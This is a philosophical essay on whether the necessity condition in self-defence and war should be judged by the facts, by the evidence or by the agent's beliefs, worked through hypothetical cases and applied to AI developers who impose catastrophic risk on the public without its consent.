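# Judging Necessity by the Facts or by the Evidence: Defensive Ethics and Disputed AI Risk Estimates

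## What the necessity condition requires and three ways to judge it

People who harm or endanger others often say they had to, because something worse would have happened otherwise. Ethics and law both allow a person to impose a harm or risk only if no less harmful option would serve well enough. Philosophers call this the necessity condition and have worked it out mainly for self-defence and war. It is also relevant to companies that build advanced artificial intelligence, which expose the public to some chance of catastrophe. Their defenders argue that going without the technology would be worse.

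In the simplest case, Attacker is about to kill Defender without justification, and Defender can save himself either by killing her or by breaking her leg. He must break her leg rather than kill her. Seth Lazar (2012), in *Necessity in Self-Defense and War*, starts from this case and the everyday idea behind it, that killing is necessary only if no less harmful option would avert the threat.

Proportionality is a separate requirement that the harm not be excessive for the good it achieves, compared with doing nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) gives the example of a woman who can avoid being slapped only by using a flamethrower to kill the person about to slap her. The killing is necessary to prevent the slap but grossly disproportionate. If an attacker threatens the defender's life and breaking the attacker's leg would stop the attack, killing the attacker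 is proportionate but unnecessary.

Whether one option is "less harmful" than another depends on the harm to everyone, not only to the attacker. Suppose Defender can stop Attacker by shooting her in the arm or in the leg, with equal harm to her, but the leg shot might also hit a bystander. Lazar concludes that the leg shot fails the necessity condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a victim who can escape a culpable attacker either by pushing him off a ledge, which will break the attacker's leg, or by jumping off and breaking his own arm. The broken leg is the worse injury, yet most people think the victim may push. One common explanation is that the condition concerns morally weighted harm, in which harm to a culpable attacker counts less than harm to a victim or a bystander.

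"Well enough" is also a matter of degree. If killing an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of saving the victim and breaking the attacker's arm has a 10 per cent chance, killing still seems necessary. If breaking the arm has a 70 per cent chance, perhaps killing no longer seems necessary.

### Facts, evidence and beliefs

All these judgements compare what a person did with what the other options would have done, which people under threat seldom know. Someone who says "I had no choice" may be right given the facts, right only given what he could have known, or sincere but mistaken.

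Derek Parfit gave the standard vocabulary for these differences in *On What Matters* (2011). He starts with the ordinary sense of "wrong" that we use for people who know all the relevant facts, and defines three other senses from it. The Philosophers' Magazine article *not knowing everything that matters* quotes his definitions. An act is wrong in the fact-relative sense when it would be wrong in the ordinary sense if the agent knew all the morally relevant facts. It is wrong in the belief-relative sense when it would be wrong in the ordinary sense if the agent's beliefs about those facts were true. It is wrong in the evidence-relative sense when it would be wrong in the ordinary sense if the agent believed what the available evidence gives decisive reasons to believe, and those beliefs were true.

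The blog post *Parfit on Moral Concepts* (2011) goes through Parfit's own examples, which involve a doctor. In one, the doctor gives a treatment that is almost certain to save the patient and justifiably believes that it will, but the patient dies. The act is wrong only in the fact-relative sense. In another, the doctor is convinced on no good grounds that a deadly treatment will work, and it kills the patient. This act is wrong in the fact-relative and evidence-relative senses but right in the belief-relative sense. If the patient survives by luck, the act is wrong only in the evidence-relative sense. If a doctor tries to poison a patient but happens to prescribe the cure, the act is wrong only in the belief-relative sense.

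Parfit thought we need all of these senses, since people who use only some of them "may needlessly disagree". The senses also answer different questions. For example, Parfit thought blame depends mainly on what the agent believed, so the would-be poisoner is blameworthy whether or not the patient lives.

The word "wrong" may not have several senses. An essay in The Philosophers' Magazine discusses a rival view, that the word has one sense and we vary what we take as given: all the facts, the person's evidence or her beliefs. The essay finds this view unsatisfactory too, because no limited set of facts settles what a person ought to do. For instance, whether a promise binds her depends on whether she made it under duress. This dispute matters little for the ethics of defence, because on either view we can ask three questions about a defender, and their answers can differ.

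A more practical difficulty arises when the agent has only probabilities to go on, as in Parfit's mineshafts case. A hundred miners are underground as floodwater rises, all in shaft A or all in shaft B, and nobody knows which. If the rescuers flood one shaft, they have an even chance of saving everyone and an even chance of killing everyone. If they flood both, ninety miners will certainly survive, so flooding both is plainly the responsible choice. But Kiesewetter (2012), in *A Dilemma for Parfit's Conception of Normativity*, points out that the rescuers have no false beliefs. If everything they believe is true, then what they ought to do, given all the facts, is flood the empty shaft, whichever it is. Parfit's "if these beliefs were true" formula therefore gives the wrong result here.

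The option the evidence supports has to be something like the one with the best prospects, given how likely each outcome is. Parfit moves in this direction with "expectabilism", the principle that the right act is the one whose results are expectably best. Lazar does something similar for self-defence by comparing the harm each option risks instead of the harm it turns out to cause. Without accounting for likelihood in this way, the evidence-relative standard would be of little use for decisions about AI, because people have only probabilities to go on.

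### The button, the artery and the grenade

Three cases of Lazar's show how far the standards can diverge when the question is necessity.

In the hidden button case, Defender can shoot Attacker dead or press a button beneath his desk that raises an impenetrable barrier between them. He does not know that the button exists, and nobody could expect him to. He shoots her. The killing was unnecessary judged by all the facts, because the barrier would have saved him and hurt no one, but it was necessary judged by his evidence, because he had no reason to think he had any other defence.

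In the severed artery case, Defender knows both of his options, which are to shoot Attacker in the head or in the leg, but not how they will turn out. He shoots her in the leg, the bullet cuts an artery, and she bleeds to death. Had he aimed at her head, the bullet would have lodged in her skull without killing her. He did more harm than he needed to by the facts, but he chose correctly by the evidence, because anyone in his position would expect a leg wound to be milder.

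Lazar finds two problems with explaining the artery case by objective risk alone, on the grounds that leg shots are generally less dangerous than head shots, whatever Defender knew. First, this doesn't explain the hidden button case, since pressing the button really was less risky. Second, it depends on describing the act loosely, because a shot to the leg at exactly that spot, severing exactly that artery, was never low-risk.

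The luck is reversed in the grenade case, where Attacker is standing next to Bystander. Defender could kill Attacker with a shot to the head, which would leave Bystander unharmed, but he throws a grenade instead. Attacker's body happens to block the whole explosion, Bystander escapes injury, and Attacker miraculously survives. Judged by the facts, throwing the grenade was the least harmful way for Defender to save himself, but judged by the evidence it was reckless, because it was very likely to cause harm that a single bullet would have avoided.

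Lazar gives verdicts by the facts and by the evidence only. The last column below applies Parfit's belief-relative definition to the same acts.

| What Defender did | By the facts | By the evidence | By Defender's beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shot Attacker dead, unaware of the button | Unnecessary | Necessary | Necessary |
| Shot Attacker in the leg and cut an artery | Unnecessary | Necessary | Necessary, if he thought a leg wound the milder |
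| Threw a grenade that harmed nobody | Necessary | Unnecessary | Unnecessary if he saw the danger; necessary if he was sure, however foolishly, that it would do no harm |

As the grenade row shows, judging by the facts is stricter on the unlucky and more lenient on those who gamble and win, so it is not always the stricter policy. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) describes a historical case with some of the same structure. Before the first nuclear test in July 1945, Manhattan Project physicists investigated whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They thought it very unlikely, though in their written report they still called further work on the question "highly desirable". We now know that ignition could not have happened, so by the facts that particular risk was nil. But the atmosphere's survival does not show whether the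 physicists' evidence was good enough to proceed on.

### Harming attackers and endangering the innocent

In the cases so far, most of the harm falls on someone who is trying to kill. This matters because there are two different ways to justify harming a person, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares.

One justification appeals to liability to defensive harm. A man who tries to murder a rival out of jealousy temporarily lacks the usual right not to be killed. The rival does not wrong him by using lethal force if nothing less will stop him. The attacker has no claim to compensation and may not fight back.

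The other is a lesser-evil justification. In the standard example, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and an engineer can turn it onto a side-track where it will kill one workman. The workman has done nothing to lose his right not to be killed. If the engineer may turn the trolley, it is because doing so prevents far more harm, which overrides his right. Because he still has that right, the good must exceed the harm by a wide margin. People harmed in this way are usually thought to have a claim to compensation, and some philosophers hold that they are also permitted to resist.

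Members of the public whom an AI catastrophe might kill are in the workman's position. Philosophers disagree about what makes a person liable. Some say a person must be blameworthy for an unjust threat, and others say moral responsibility for one is enough, even without blame. Judith Jarvis Thomson's account is the broadest, and covers even a man blown down a well by the wind who will crush the person at the bottom. None of these accounts makes someone liable merely for being alive while a company trains a powerful model. She threatens nobody, so a developer cannot discount the harm to her as a defender discounts harm to an attacker.

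Public consent would also free the developer from needing a lesser-evil justification, but the public has not given it. Häggström imagines a taxi driver who, unlike the developer, asks the family in the back seat whether to try jumping an opening drawbridge. Häggström concedes that informed consent of the medical kind would not work for projects on this scale, since giving every individual a veto would block them all. Häggström instead asks for democratic consent from well-informed voters in elections where AI risk is a central issue, and finds none at present.

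A developer might also compare building AI to driving. Jonathan Quong argues that we have no right that other people refrain from careful driving, because the practice is so beneficial overall that it shapes what rights we have. If careful AI development were similar, it would infringe no one's rights and need no special justification. But the argument depends on the practice's benefits outweighing its dangers. Few people doubt that they do for driving, but this is disputed for advanced AI, so the comparison cannot settle the matter in the developer's favour.

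The AI case differs from the trolley case in one important way: the workman gains nothing from his death, whereas the people AI endangers might also be the people it saves. Nick Bostrom (2026) emphasizes this in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, arguing that developing superintelligence is less like playing Russian roulette than like having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone now alive will eventually die. This possible benefit affects the weighing, perhaps a great deal. But it does not mean the public has consented to the risk, and a surgeon who operated on people without their consent would still have to explain what entitled him to do it.

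Developers do offer such explanations. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that not building the technology would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, though he also thinks that building it too fast is reckless. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he adds that the size of the danger depends on how people build AI. That makes the necessity condition relevant, because there are then more than two options to compare. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replies in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the best option is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown.

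A developer who claims that going ahead is necessary is claiming that no less dangerous course, such as waiting, slowing down or building something more limited, would protect people well enough. This claim depends on two probabilities. AI risk is the probability that developing or deploying advanced AI causes a global catastrophe. Background risk is the probability of catastrophe or death from other causes, which advanced AI might reduce. The developer needs to estimate both, and how each would change under every alternative. Informed people disagree about these numbers by margins large enough to reverse the conclusion. A developer who sincerely trusts its own estimates will pass the belief-relative test almost automatically, while nobody can yet apply the fact-relative test.

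## The case for judging necessity by the facts

Defender shoots Attacker dead because he does not know that a hidden button would have stopped her harmlessly. Some philosophers hold that he was excused, not justified. On their view, the facts alone settle whether a harm was necessary, and a defender's ignorance affects only whether we should blame him. The best-known versions of this view come from Judith Jarvis Thomson and Jeff McMahan.

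Thomson (1991), in *Self-Defense*, starts with a man who hates you and drives a truck at you across a meadow. You can't outrun the truck, but you have an antitank gun. Thomson holds that you may blow up the truck and kill him, and insists that this is a permission, not an excuse. A person who has only an excuse ought not to have done what he did, though he is less at fault for it or not at fault at all. The permission depends on your really needing to fire. If waving the gun and shouting a threat would stop the driver, you must do that instead.

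Thomson gives the same verdict if the driver is blameless because a villain injected him with a drug that made him temporarily insane. She also gives it for a man whom a villain has pushed off a cliff, and who will crush you unless you shift your awning and deflect him onto the road below. In each case the person will violate your right not to be killed unless you kill him, and Thomson concludes that he has no right that you not kill him. She does not appeal to your beliefs in this explanation. Thomson also argues that a person's intentions and faults have no bearing on what he may do. In one example, Alfred wants his wife dead and buys what he thinks is poison, but it is the only cure for her illness. Thomson holds that he may give it to her because she needs it to live.

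McMahan (2005), in *Self-Defense and Culpability*, applies a similar view to mistakes. In a case he takes from the legal theorist Kimberly Ferzan, Threatener puts one bullet in a revolver, spins the chambers, points the gun at Defender's head and starts to squeeze the trigger. Defender kills her, and the chamber turns out to have been empty. Most people think Defender was justified. They are much less inclined to say so if Threatener is an actor in a play, holding an unloaded gun, whom Defender reasonably mistakes for a murderer. McMahan thinks that in both cases Defender acted reasonably but did the wrong thing, and has a full excuse. His book *Killing in War* (2009) states the idea generally: "facts that are independent of the agent's beliefs" explain an objective justification. Steinhoff (2020) quotes this statement in order to attack it in *The indispensable mental element of justification*.

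### Rights, advice and the search for evidence

One argument for the view begins with the person who gets hurt. Applied to the hidden button, it goes like this:

1. Everyone has a right not to be killed. Someone who kills a person who still has that right wrongs her, unless the killing prevents far greater harm.
2. An attacker loses the right only against force that is needed to stop her.
3. Whether force is needed to stop her depends on what she is doing and what else would stop her, not on what the defender knows.
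4. The barrier would have stopped Attacker without hurting her.
5. So Attacker still had her right not to be shot, and Defender wronged her.

On Thomson's account, attackers lose rights because of what they are about to do, and McMahan limits how much they lose. Victor Tadros's article *Duty and Liability* (2012) lists the conditions that McMahan's *Killing in War* sets for liability to attack, including that killing the person is necessary to avert the threat. McMahan's *The Limits of Self-Defense* (2016) defends the same limit, arguing that in one sense of "necessary" people are liable only to necessary harm.

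It seems odd that my right not to be killed should depend on what somebody else knows. In a case of McMahan's, Threatener is about to give Defender a sharp pinch. Defender thinks she is trying to kill him, doesn't notice that he could walk away, and hits her on the head harder than he means to, which kills her. We may excuse him if his beliefs were reasonable, but it is hard to believe that they took away her right to life.

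The most disputable premise is that an attacker loses her right only against necessary force. Steinhoff (2015), in *Self-Defense and the Necessity Condition*, denies this for culpable attackers. He holds that, as a matter of reciprocity, they also forfeit certain rights against unnecessary force. If he is right, Defender may not have wronged Attacker by shooting her unnecessarily. But Steinhoff accepts the premise for innocent aggressors, so the argument still applies to Thomson's drugged driver. The argument doesn't need the premise for bystanders, who have done nothing that could make them lose a right.

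A second argument involves an adviser. Suppose the colleague who installed the button is on the phone to Defender when Attacker bursts in. Defender asks her, "Do I have to shoot?" She would say no and tell him where the button is. That answers the question he asked, and it was true before she said it, because the button was under the desk all along. So shooting would have been just as unnecessary if she had never picked up the phone.

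McMahan reasons similarly about the revolver. If Defender had known that the chamber was empty, it would clearly have been wrong to kill Threatener, and McMahan does not see how ignorance could make a wrongful act rightful. Thomson uses an advice scene too, though to show that intentions are irrelevant. A pilot asks whether he may bomb a munitions factory next to a children's hospital. Thomson says it would be a "queer performance" to tell him that the answer depends on which one he intends to destroy, as if he should decide by looking inward. Likewise, a colleague who knew about the button would not help Defender by telling him "that depends on what you know."

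Once the adviser speaks, however, Defender's evidence changes, so someone who judges by the evidence will also tell him to press the button. The two views disagree only about the case in which nobody calls, and in that case what an adviser would say can be a poor guide to what Defender ought to do. An adviser who knew which shaft the trapped miners were in would tell the rescuers to flood the other one, but rescuers who have no adviser should flood both. The argument establishes that "Do I have to?" is ordinarily a question about the facts, but not that a person who gets the answer wrong through no fault of his own has acted without justification.

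The third argument is about why people look for evidence. If Defender had ten minutes' warning, he would search the room for another way out, because he would want to know whether he was going to have to shoot. He would think there was something to find, and that he might miss it. But if necessity depended on his present evidence, he would have his answer before he searched, and finding the button would replace one true answer with another. So what he wants to know must be a matter of fact, and evidence is valuable because it helps him find out.

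McMahan makes a related point against Ferzan, who holds that once an attacker is culpable, the defender's own beliefs about necessity are decisive, even if they are unreasonable. A defender would then have no moral reason to get those beliefs right, and McMahan thinks it is plainly wrong of him not to try. This objection is much stronger against judging by beliefs than against judging by evidence, because someone who judges by the evidence can say that evidence of high stakes and spare time is itself a reason to keep looking. The argument still supports the point that a careful defender is trying to get the facts right, but it doesn't settle whether he acts unjustifiably when he tries properly and fails.

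### A charge of contradiction

The legal scholar Russell Christopher has argued in several papers, including a reply to Thomson, that a purely factual account of self-defence leads to logical contradictions. Among those who share his doubts about the account, Lazar calls this critique compelling, while Steinhoff finds it ingenious but open to "severe doubts" and prefers not to rely on it.

Thomson's account might lead to a contradiction. Suppose two people set out at the same moment to murder each other, each unaware of the other's plan. Each is about to violate the other's right not to be killed, so each lacks that right. But if neither has the right, neither is about to violate it, and so neither has lost it. Thomson could reply that each loses the right by attacking someone who had it until then. That removes the contradiction, but it lets both of them shoot, which conflicts with Thomson's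 view elsewhere that if one person may kill in self-defence, the other may not fight back.

Such cases are rare, and judging by something other than the facts doesn't always avoid them. Steinhoff notes that Eduardo Rivera-López has found a contradiction in some accounts that include the defender's state of mind. Ordinary cases are a more serious problem for the factual view.

### Too demanding to be met

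In *Necessity in Self-Defense and War*, Lazar points out that a defender who can shoot an attacker dead can almost always shoot her at a place and angle that would disable her without killing her. He doesn't know where to aim to do this, but on a factual standard that makes no difference. Lethal defence would then almost never be necessary, and so almost never permissible, which Lazar calls "a very short route to pacifism".

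Steinhoff takes the point further. Jill shoots Earl dead just as he is about to murder a business rival. If she had fired at one exact moment with her gun in one exact position, her bullet would have hit Earl's in mid-air and knocked it off course. Another shot, also physically possible, could have knocked him unconscious. So she didn't need to kill him. By the same reasoning, war is unnecessary. A country facing an aggressive dictator could telephone him and tell him where his bunkers are, what he ate yesterday and where he plans to go tomorrow, which would probably terrify him enough to negotiate. Nobody knows these things, but anyone is able to pick up a phone and say the words.

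Steinhoff concludes that the standard is too strict and useless as a guide to action, because people could comply with it only by extraordinary luck.

McMahan already took this point seriously in 2005. In *Star Trek*, Mr Spock can subdue an assailant harmlessly by gripping his shoulder. Suppose that this grip had always worked for everyone, but we had never found out. McMahan says it would be a mistake to infer that self-defence against unarmed assailants has seldom been necessary, or that it was unjustified whenever the grip would have worked. This is a large concession, because the unknown grip looks just like the hidden button. At that point, McMahan held firmly that the facts determine whether there is a threat at all, as with the actor and the empty chamber, but was much less firm that they determine whether there is another way to stop a real one.

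### Excuses, guidance and ability

Defenders of the factual view can reply that the standard is less harsh than it sounds, because people who innocently fail to meet it have an excuse. McMahan would judge the man who shoots Threatener no differently from one whose attacker's gun really was about to fire. He also does not think that an onlooker who knows the chamber is empty may kill the man to save Threatener, since she culpably created the danger.

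This answers the worry about blame, but it makes almost every defender in history an excused wrongdoer, which the view's holders did not set out to show. Thomson denies that you would merely have an excuse for killing the drugged driver, calling that idea "an excessively high-minded conception" of what morality requires. She can say you are permitted to kill him because she stipulates that blowing up the truck is the only way to stop him. In a real case, some perfectly placed shot would nearly always stop the truck and spare the driver.

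An excuse is even less help to McMahan, because his theory of war depends on the difference between justification and excuse. McMahan's *Self-Defense Against Justified Threateners* describes a bomber crew that can save a hundred civilians only by hitting a target whose debris will kill five villagers in a neutral country. McMahan argues that because the mission is justified by the facts, the crew are not liable to be killed in the villagers' defence. A merely excused crew would not have that protection. He uses the same idea to argue that soldiers fighting a just war are not liable to attack, while soldiers fighting an unjust one are. If Steinhoff is right that no real act of war is necessary by the facts, then no real soldiers have this protection, and the two sides are again morally equal.

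Another reply is that Steinhoff confuses a criterion of rightness, which tells us what makes an act right, with a decision procedure, which is a method for choosing what to do. The two can differ. The best investment is the one that will earn the most, but "buy whatever will earn the most" is useless as a method, so a sensible investor diversifies. Similarly, the least harmful effective act might be the right one even though a defender should follow a simpler rule, such as using the mildest means he knows to be reliable.

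This seems a fair answer to the complaint about guidance, since a claim can be true even if it is hard to act on. Oddly, McMahan declines to use it. In the 2005 paper he says that morality cannot guide people one way and classify their acts another, and that its two functions "have to speak with a single voice". He says instead that morality can often guide people only to what is reasonable, and that they may find out afterwards whether it was permissible. This seems little different in practice, since people would then be guided by what is reasonable rather than by what is permissible.

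The reply is weaker against the charge that the standard demands too much. An investor who diversifies hopes to come close to the best return, but a defender who has followed Lazar's argument knows before he fires that his shot will almost certainly be unnecessary by the facts, and so wrong. If he takes the criterion seriously, he seems to have a reason not to fire. If he should fire anyway, we need to explain why he should do something he can be nearly sure is wrong. The rescuers who flood both mineshafts are in the same position, yet most of us think they simply do the right thing.

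A more promising reply limits which options count. Whether an act is necessary depends on what else the defender could do, and Jill couldn't really hit a bullet in flight. Steinhoff answers that Jill lacks only knowledge, since she is physically able to hold her gun in any position. One of his critics objects that the phone call to the dictator, too, would work only by luck, just as a coin-flipping machine might produce a hundred heads in a row but couldn't do so reliably. Steinhoff replies that a caller who knew the secrets would be like a gambler who knew the next hundred tosses and could reliably call them all.

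He also considers the suggestion that a person's options exclude acts she doesn't know how to do, but he thinks this would not help. If telling the dictator his secrets is the only permissible way to stop him, and you don't know them, you must do nothing, just as you must let an apple thief go if you can stop him only by killing him. This reply seems too quick. Killing the apple thief is wrong because it is disproportionate, whatever the alternatives. If telling the dictator his secrets isn't one of your options, it can't make fighting unnecessary, and fighting may be the mildest option you have.

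The main problem with the suggestion is that it makes the defender's knowledge relevant again. If Defender doesn't count as knowing how to press the hidden button because he has never heard of it, the factual view loses the case that distinguishes it. We could instead count an option as available if a person could reliably take it once told how, which would include pressing the button. This principled test probably rules out the shot at the bullet, since no human hand is steady enough to make it even with instructions. But it doesn't rule out the phone call to the dictator, which anyone could make from a script.

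### Objective probability

McMahan's later work suggests another solution. McMahan (2016), in *Proportionality and Necessity in Jus in Bello*, imagines soldiers who can save a hundred civilians in two ways. The first has a 99 per cent chance of success and requires killing ten enemy soldiers fighting for an unjust cause. The second is certain to work but will kill two innocent bystanders. McMahan thinks the soldiers should choose the first, despite its slightly lower chance of success. The necessity condition therefore requires the option that is morally best overall, weighing its probability of success against the harm it would do to people who are not liable to it. McMahan's *Necessity and Proportionality in Morality and Law* likewise compares the "expected consequences" of the alternatives.

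If probabilities count, the bullet trick is no longer a problem. A shot at a bullet in flight has almost no chance of working, so it isn't a real alternative to killing Earl.

Steinhoff objects that McMahan cannot appeal to probabilities while judging necessity by the facts, because someone who knew all the facts would know what was going to happen and would not need probabilities. If the facts are what matter, a shot that will work should count as one that works, even if it looked unlikely to. Steinhoff adds that McMahan doesn't explain what kind of probability he has in mind. The 2016 chapter partly supports this complaint. It associates probabilities with evidence-relative proportionality, contrasts this with fact-relative proportionality, which depends on what actually happens, and leaves open which to use.

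In 2005, McMahan would have agreed with Steinhoff. In his paper from that year, he considers whether Defender might be objectively justified in shooting Threatener because she exposes him to a one-in-six risk, and replies that talk of risk "smuggles epistemic considerations in". After the chambers stop spinning, the bullet is either under the hammer or it isn't. Even if the spin were genuinely random and so created an objective risk beforehand, Defender would be justified in killing her before she spun the chambers but only excused if he killed her a second later, which is absurd.

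Yet the factual view needs some account of risk. Suppose Defender does nothing and Threatener pulls the trigger on the empty chamber. Judged by the facts, she frightened him but never endangered him. Some philosophers accept that, apart from lesser wrongs such as frightening him, her act was permissible and merely revealed something bad about her, much as Thomson says of Alfred and the supposed poison. McMahan finds this hard to believe and suggests that her wrongful intention may explain why the act was wrong. But that wouldn't cover someone who meant no harm and took a reckless risk that happened to harm no one. Thomson offers no answer in her article, because she leaves open what to say when harm is only more or less probable.

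One could try to meet Steinhoff's objection by treating probabilities as facts about the world. They might be frequencies, such as how often people die from leg wounds, or tendencies built into a physical set-up. Steinhoff says he has no idea how to even begin doing this. Lazar is more open to objective probability, but as the severed artery case showed, how risky a shot is depends on how precisely we describe it, and Lazar says he doesn't know of a non-arbitrary way to choose the description.

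The same difficulty affects every case that objective probability was supposed to sort out, because an act's chance of success depends on how precisely we describe it. Phoning a dictator and guessing at his secrets would almost certainly fail, but reading him the particular sentences that happen to be true would probably succeed. Feeling around under a desk in the hope of finding a barrier is a poor form of self-defence, but pressing that particular spot on that desk is an excellent one. Proponents of the factual view have to describe the button press precisely to conclude that Defender's shot was unnecessary, but describe the phone call loosely to avoid concluding that every war is unnecessary. The obvious reason for describing an act loosely is that the person doing it couldn't have known the details, and anyone who gives that reason is judging by the evidence.

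## The case for judging necessity by the evidence

If the defender's knowledge gets into the necessity condition anyway, we might as well include it openly. Lazar does this in *Necessity in Self-Defense and War*, though he allows that the factual view may be equally valid in principle. People who ask whether killing in self-defence or war is necessary usually want to know whether it is justified or merely excused, and if necessity depended on the facts, killing would almost never be justified. Lazar therefore starts from the everyday idea of necessity and revises it whenever a case shows that it gives the wrong answer.

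### Building the definition

In ordinary English, a harm is necessary to avert a threat if and only if the defender can't avert the threat without inflicting that harm. Because harm comes in degrees, Lazar's first version counts a harm as necessary if the defender could not avert the threat by doing less harm to the attacker.

This version ignores everyone except the attacker, but it matters if a shot at Attacker's leg might also hit a bystander. Proportionality alone doesn't protect the bystander, as Lazar shows by supposing that Defender is saving nine other people as well as himself. Injuring one bystander to save ten lives might well be proportionate, but it is still unnecessary if he could save all ten without injuring her.

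Simply adding up everyone's injuries doesn't work either. Suppose the leg shot would do less total harm to Attacker and Bystander than an arm shot would do to Attacker alone. Defender would then have to injure an innocent person to reduce the harm to the person trying to kill him. Lazar therefore counts morally weighted harm.

Because of the severed artery and grenade cases, Lazar compares the harm each option risks rather than the harm it turns out to do. He also asks what a reasonable agent could do with the evidence available to Defender, because that evidence doesn't reveal the hidden button.

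So far, the definition treats every option as equally good at stopping the attack. Suppose Defender can disarm Attacker, which would break her rib, or shoot her dead. Disarming her has a 0.5 chance of saving his life, and shooting her has a 0.9 chance. Both options could avert the threat and disarming her does less harm, so the definition requires him to disarm her. It would require this even if disarming her had only a 0.1 chance of success. Lazar objects that this gives no weight to the interests of the person under attack.

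One remedy is to consider only options with a sufficiently high chance of success, but any cut-off would be arbitrary. Lazar next tries letting proportionality set the limit. Defender may seek the best chance of survival he can get without doing disproportionate harm, and must then choose the least harmful way of getting a chance at least that good. This allows him to shoot when shooting gives him a 0.9 chance and disarming Attacker gives him 0.5. But it also allows him to shoot when disarming her gives him 0.85, so he may kill her for an extra 0.05 instead of breaking her rib. Similarly, if Attacker will use a bystander as a human shield when Defender shoots, he would not have to give up the advantage of shooting for the bystander's sake, however small that advantage is.

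Another version could follow the law of armed conflict, which requires commanders to choose the target that endangers civilians least among those offering a similar military advantage. Defender would likewise look for the least harmful option with a "similar or better" chance of success. But someone would have to decide how close counts as similar, and the same problem would recur for options just outside that limit.

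Lazar concludes that no cut-off will work. In his final definition, we compare the option Defender is considering with each less harmful alternative in turn. The option is necessary if a reasonable agent with Defender's evidence would judge, in every comparison, that the extra protection for the people under threat justifies the extra risk of morally weighted harm.

To illustrate with invented weights, suppose Defender's death counts as 100 units of harm, Attacker's death as 30 because she is culpable, and her broken rib as 1. Suppose also that Attacker is certain to suffer whichever injury Defender chooses, so shooting her does 29 more units of harm than disarming her. Shooting gives Defender a 0.9 chance of survival. If disarming her gives him a 0.5 chance, shooting adds 0.4, which is worth 40 units, so it is necessary. If disarming her gives him a 0.85 chance, shooting adds only 0.05,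 worth 5 units, so it is unnecessary. Shooting stops being necessary once the chance of disarming her successfully passes 0.61. Lazar warns that nobody has such precise figures in practice.

Lazar also describes options as pairs of numbers, with the weighted harm inflicted first and the weighted harm averted second. If Defender can choose between [10, 10] and [11, 10], the second option is unnecessary, because the extra unit of harm achieves nothing. If he can choose between [10, 10] and [15, 14], the second option inflicts five more units of harm to avert only four more. Lazar says one unit is superfluous here too, so his definition stays close to the ordinary meaning of "unnecessary".

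In both examples the rejected option causes more harm than it averts, so it would be disproportionate even without an alternative. If the numbers are instead [2, 10] and [7, 14], the second option averts twice as much harm as it causes, so it is proportionate. But it is still unnecessary, because it causes five more units of harm than the first to avert four more.

Surprisingly, several options can be necessary at once in Lazar's sense. Suppose that Defender can shoot Attacker, behead her with a samurai sword, break her arm or do nothing. Shooting her is the most likely to save him, while beheading her and breaking her arm give him the same, lower chance of survival. Beheading her is unnecessary, because breaking her arm works just as well. But shooting her can be necessary if the better chance of survival justifies her death, and breaking her arm can be necessary too, since it is much better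 for Defender than doing nothing. He may choose either, so a harm can be necessary without being his only option.

Lazar's definition also nearly makes a separate proportionality test redundant, because doing nothing is usually one of the alternatives, and we test proportionality by comparing an option with doing nothing. The two conditions can diverge when every option is disproportionate. In Lazar's example, Attacker is about to break Defender's wrist while Defender's foot is on a pressure pad. If he keeps it there, a device will kill Attacker, and if he lifts it, another device will put her in hospital for a year. He should lift his foot because nothing else he can do is less harmful, but saving a wrist doesn't justify a year in hospital. Lazar prefers to call this the lesser wrong rather than justified self-defence.

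### Two unmarked darts

Defender knows that some perfectly aimed shot would disable Attacker without killing her, but he doesn't know which shot that is. Lazar uses this point to answer the objection that killing is unnecessary even on Defender's own evidence.

*The "Prospective View" of Obligation* (Smith, 2011) describes Michael Zimmerman's version of Frank Jackson's example. Jill is a doctor whose patient, John, has a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug B will partly cure him. One of drugs A and C will cure him completely and the other will kill him, but Jill cannot tell which. Without treatment he will have the condition permanently. Zimmerman gives a complete cure a value of 50, a partial cure 40, no treatment 0 and death −100. The expected value of drug A is therefore (0.5 × 50) + (0.5 × −100) = −25. Drug C has the same expected value, while drug B is worth 40 for certain. Almost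 everyone agrees that Jill should prescribe B, although she knows that one of the other drugs would be better.

In *Moral Decision Guides* (2022), Smith traces this type of case to Donald Regan's *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*. Parfit's mineshafts case is of the same type. In *What We Together Do* (1988), Parfit discusses an early version of it and says the rescuers ought to make the safe choice, even though it is "certain to be objectively wrong".

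We can adapt the example to self-defence. Attacker is about to kill Defender, who can certainly stop her by breaking her arm. He also has two unmarked darts, either of which would certainly stop her. One is a harmless sedative and the other is lethal. He can't tell which is which and has no time to find out. A broken arm counts as 5 units of morally weighted harm and death counts as 100.

| What Defender does | Harm if the left dart is the sedative | Harm if the right dart is the sedative | Expected harm |
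|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks her arm | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Fires the left dart | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Fires the right dart | 100 | 0 | 50 |

Judged by the facts, breaking her arm is unnecessary, because one of the darts would have stopped her without hurting her. It is still Defender's only reasonable option. If he fired a dart that happened to be the sedative, he would meet the factual standard, but he would have taken an even chance of killing someone he could have stopped by breaking her arm.

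This case is harder for the factual view than the hidden button case. The man who doesn't know about the button has a false belief about his options, so it is natural to say his ignorance excuses him. The man with the darts, however, has no false beliefs, and he knows before he acts that there is a less harmful way to stop Attacker than breaking her arm. We usually excuse people for ignorance when they didn't realise they were doing something wrong, but if breaking her arm is wrong, he realises it.

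It matters that there are two darts. If there were only one, equally likely to be the sedative or the lethal one, Defender should still break Attacker's arm, but a believer in the factual view could say that Defender doesn't know whether this is necessary and is playing safe. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Ignorance and Moral Obligation*, a review of a later book by Zimmerman, makes this point about medicine. A doctor who withholds a single risky drug is not choosing something she believes to be wrong. With two darts, Defender knows that breaking Attacker's arm fails the factual test.

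A rule telling him to do whatever is most likely to pass that test would not help, because he would have to fire a dart. Each dart has an even chance of being the least harmful option, while breaking her arm has no chance. Parfit rejects this kind of rule as too simple. Judging by the evidence takes into account how bad it would be to guess wrong, as well as which guess about the facts is most likely to be right.

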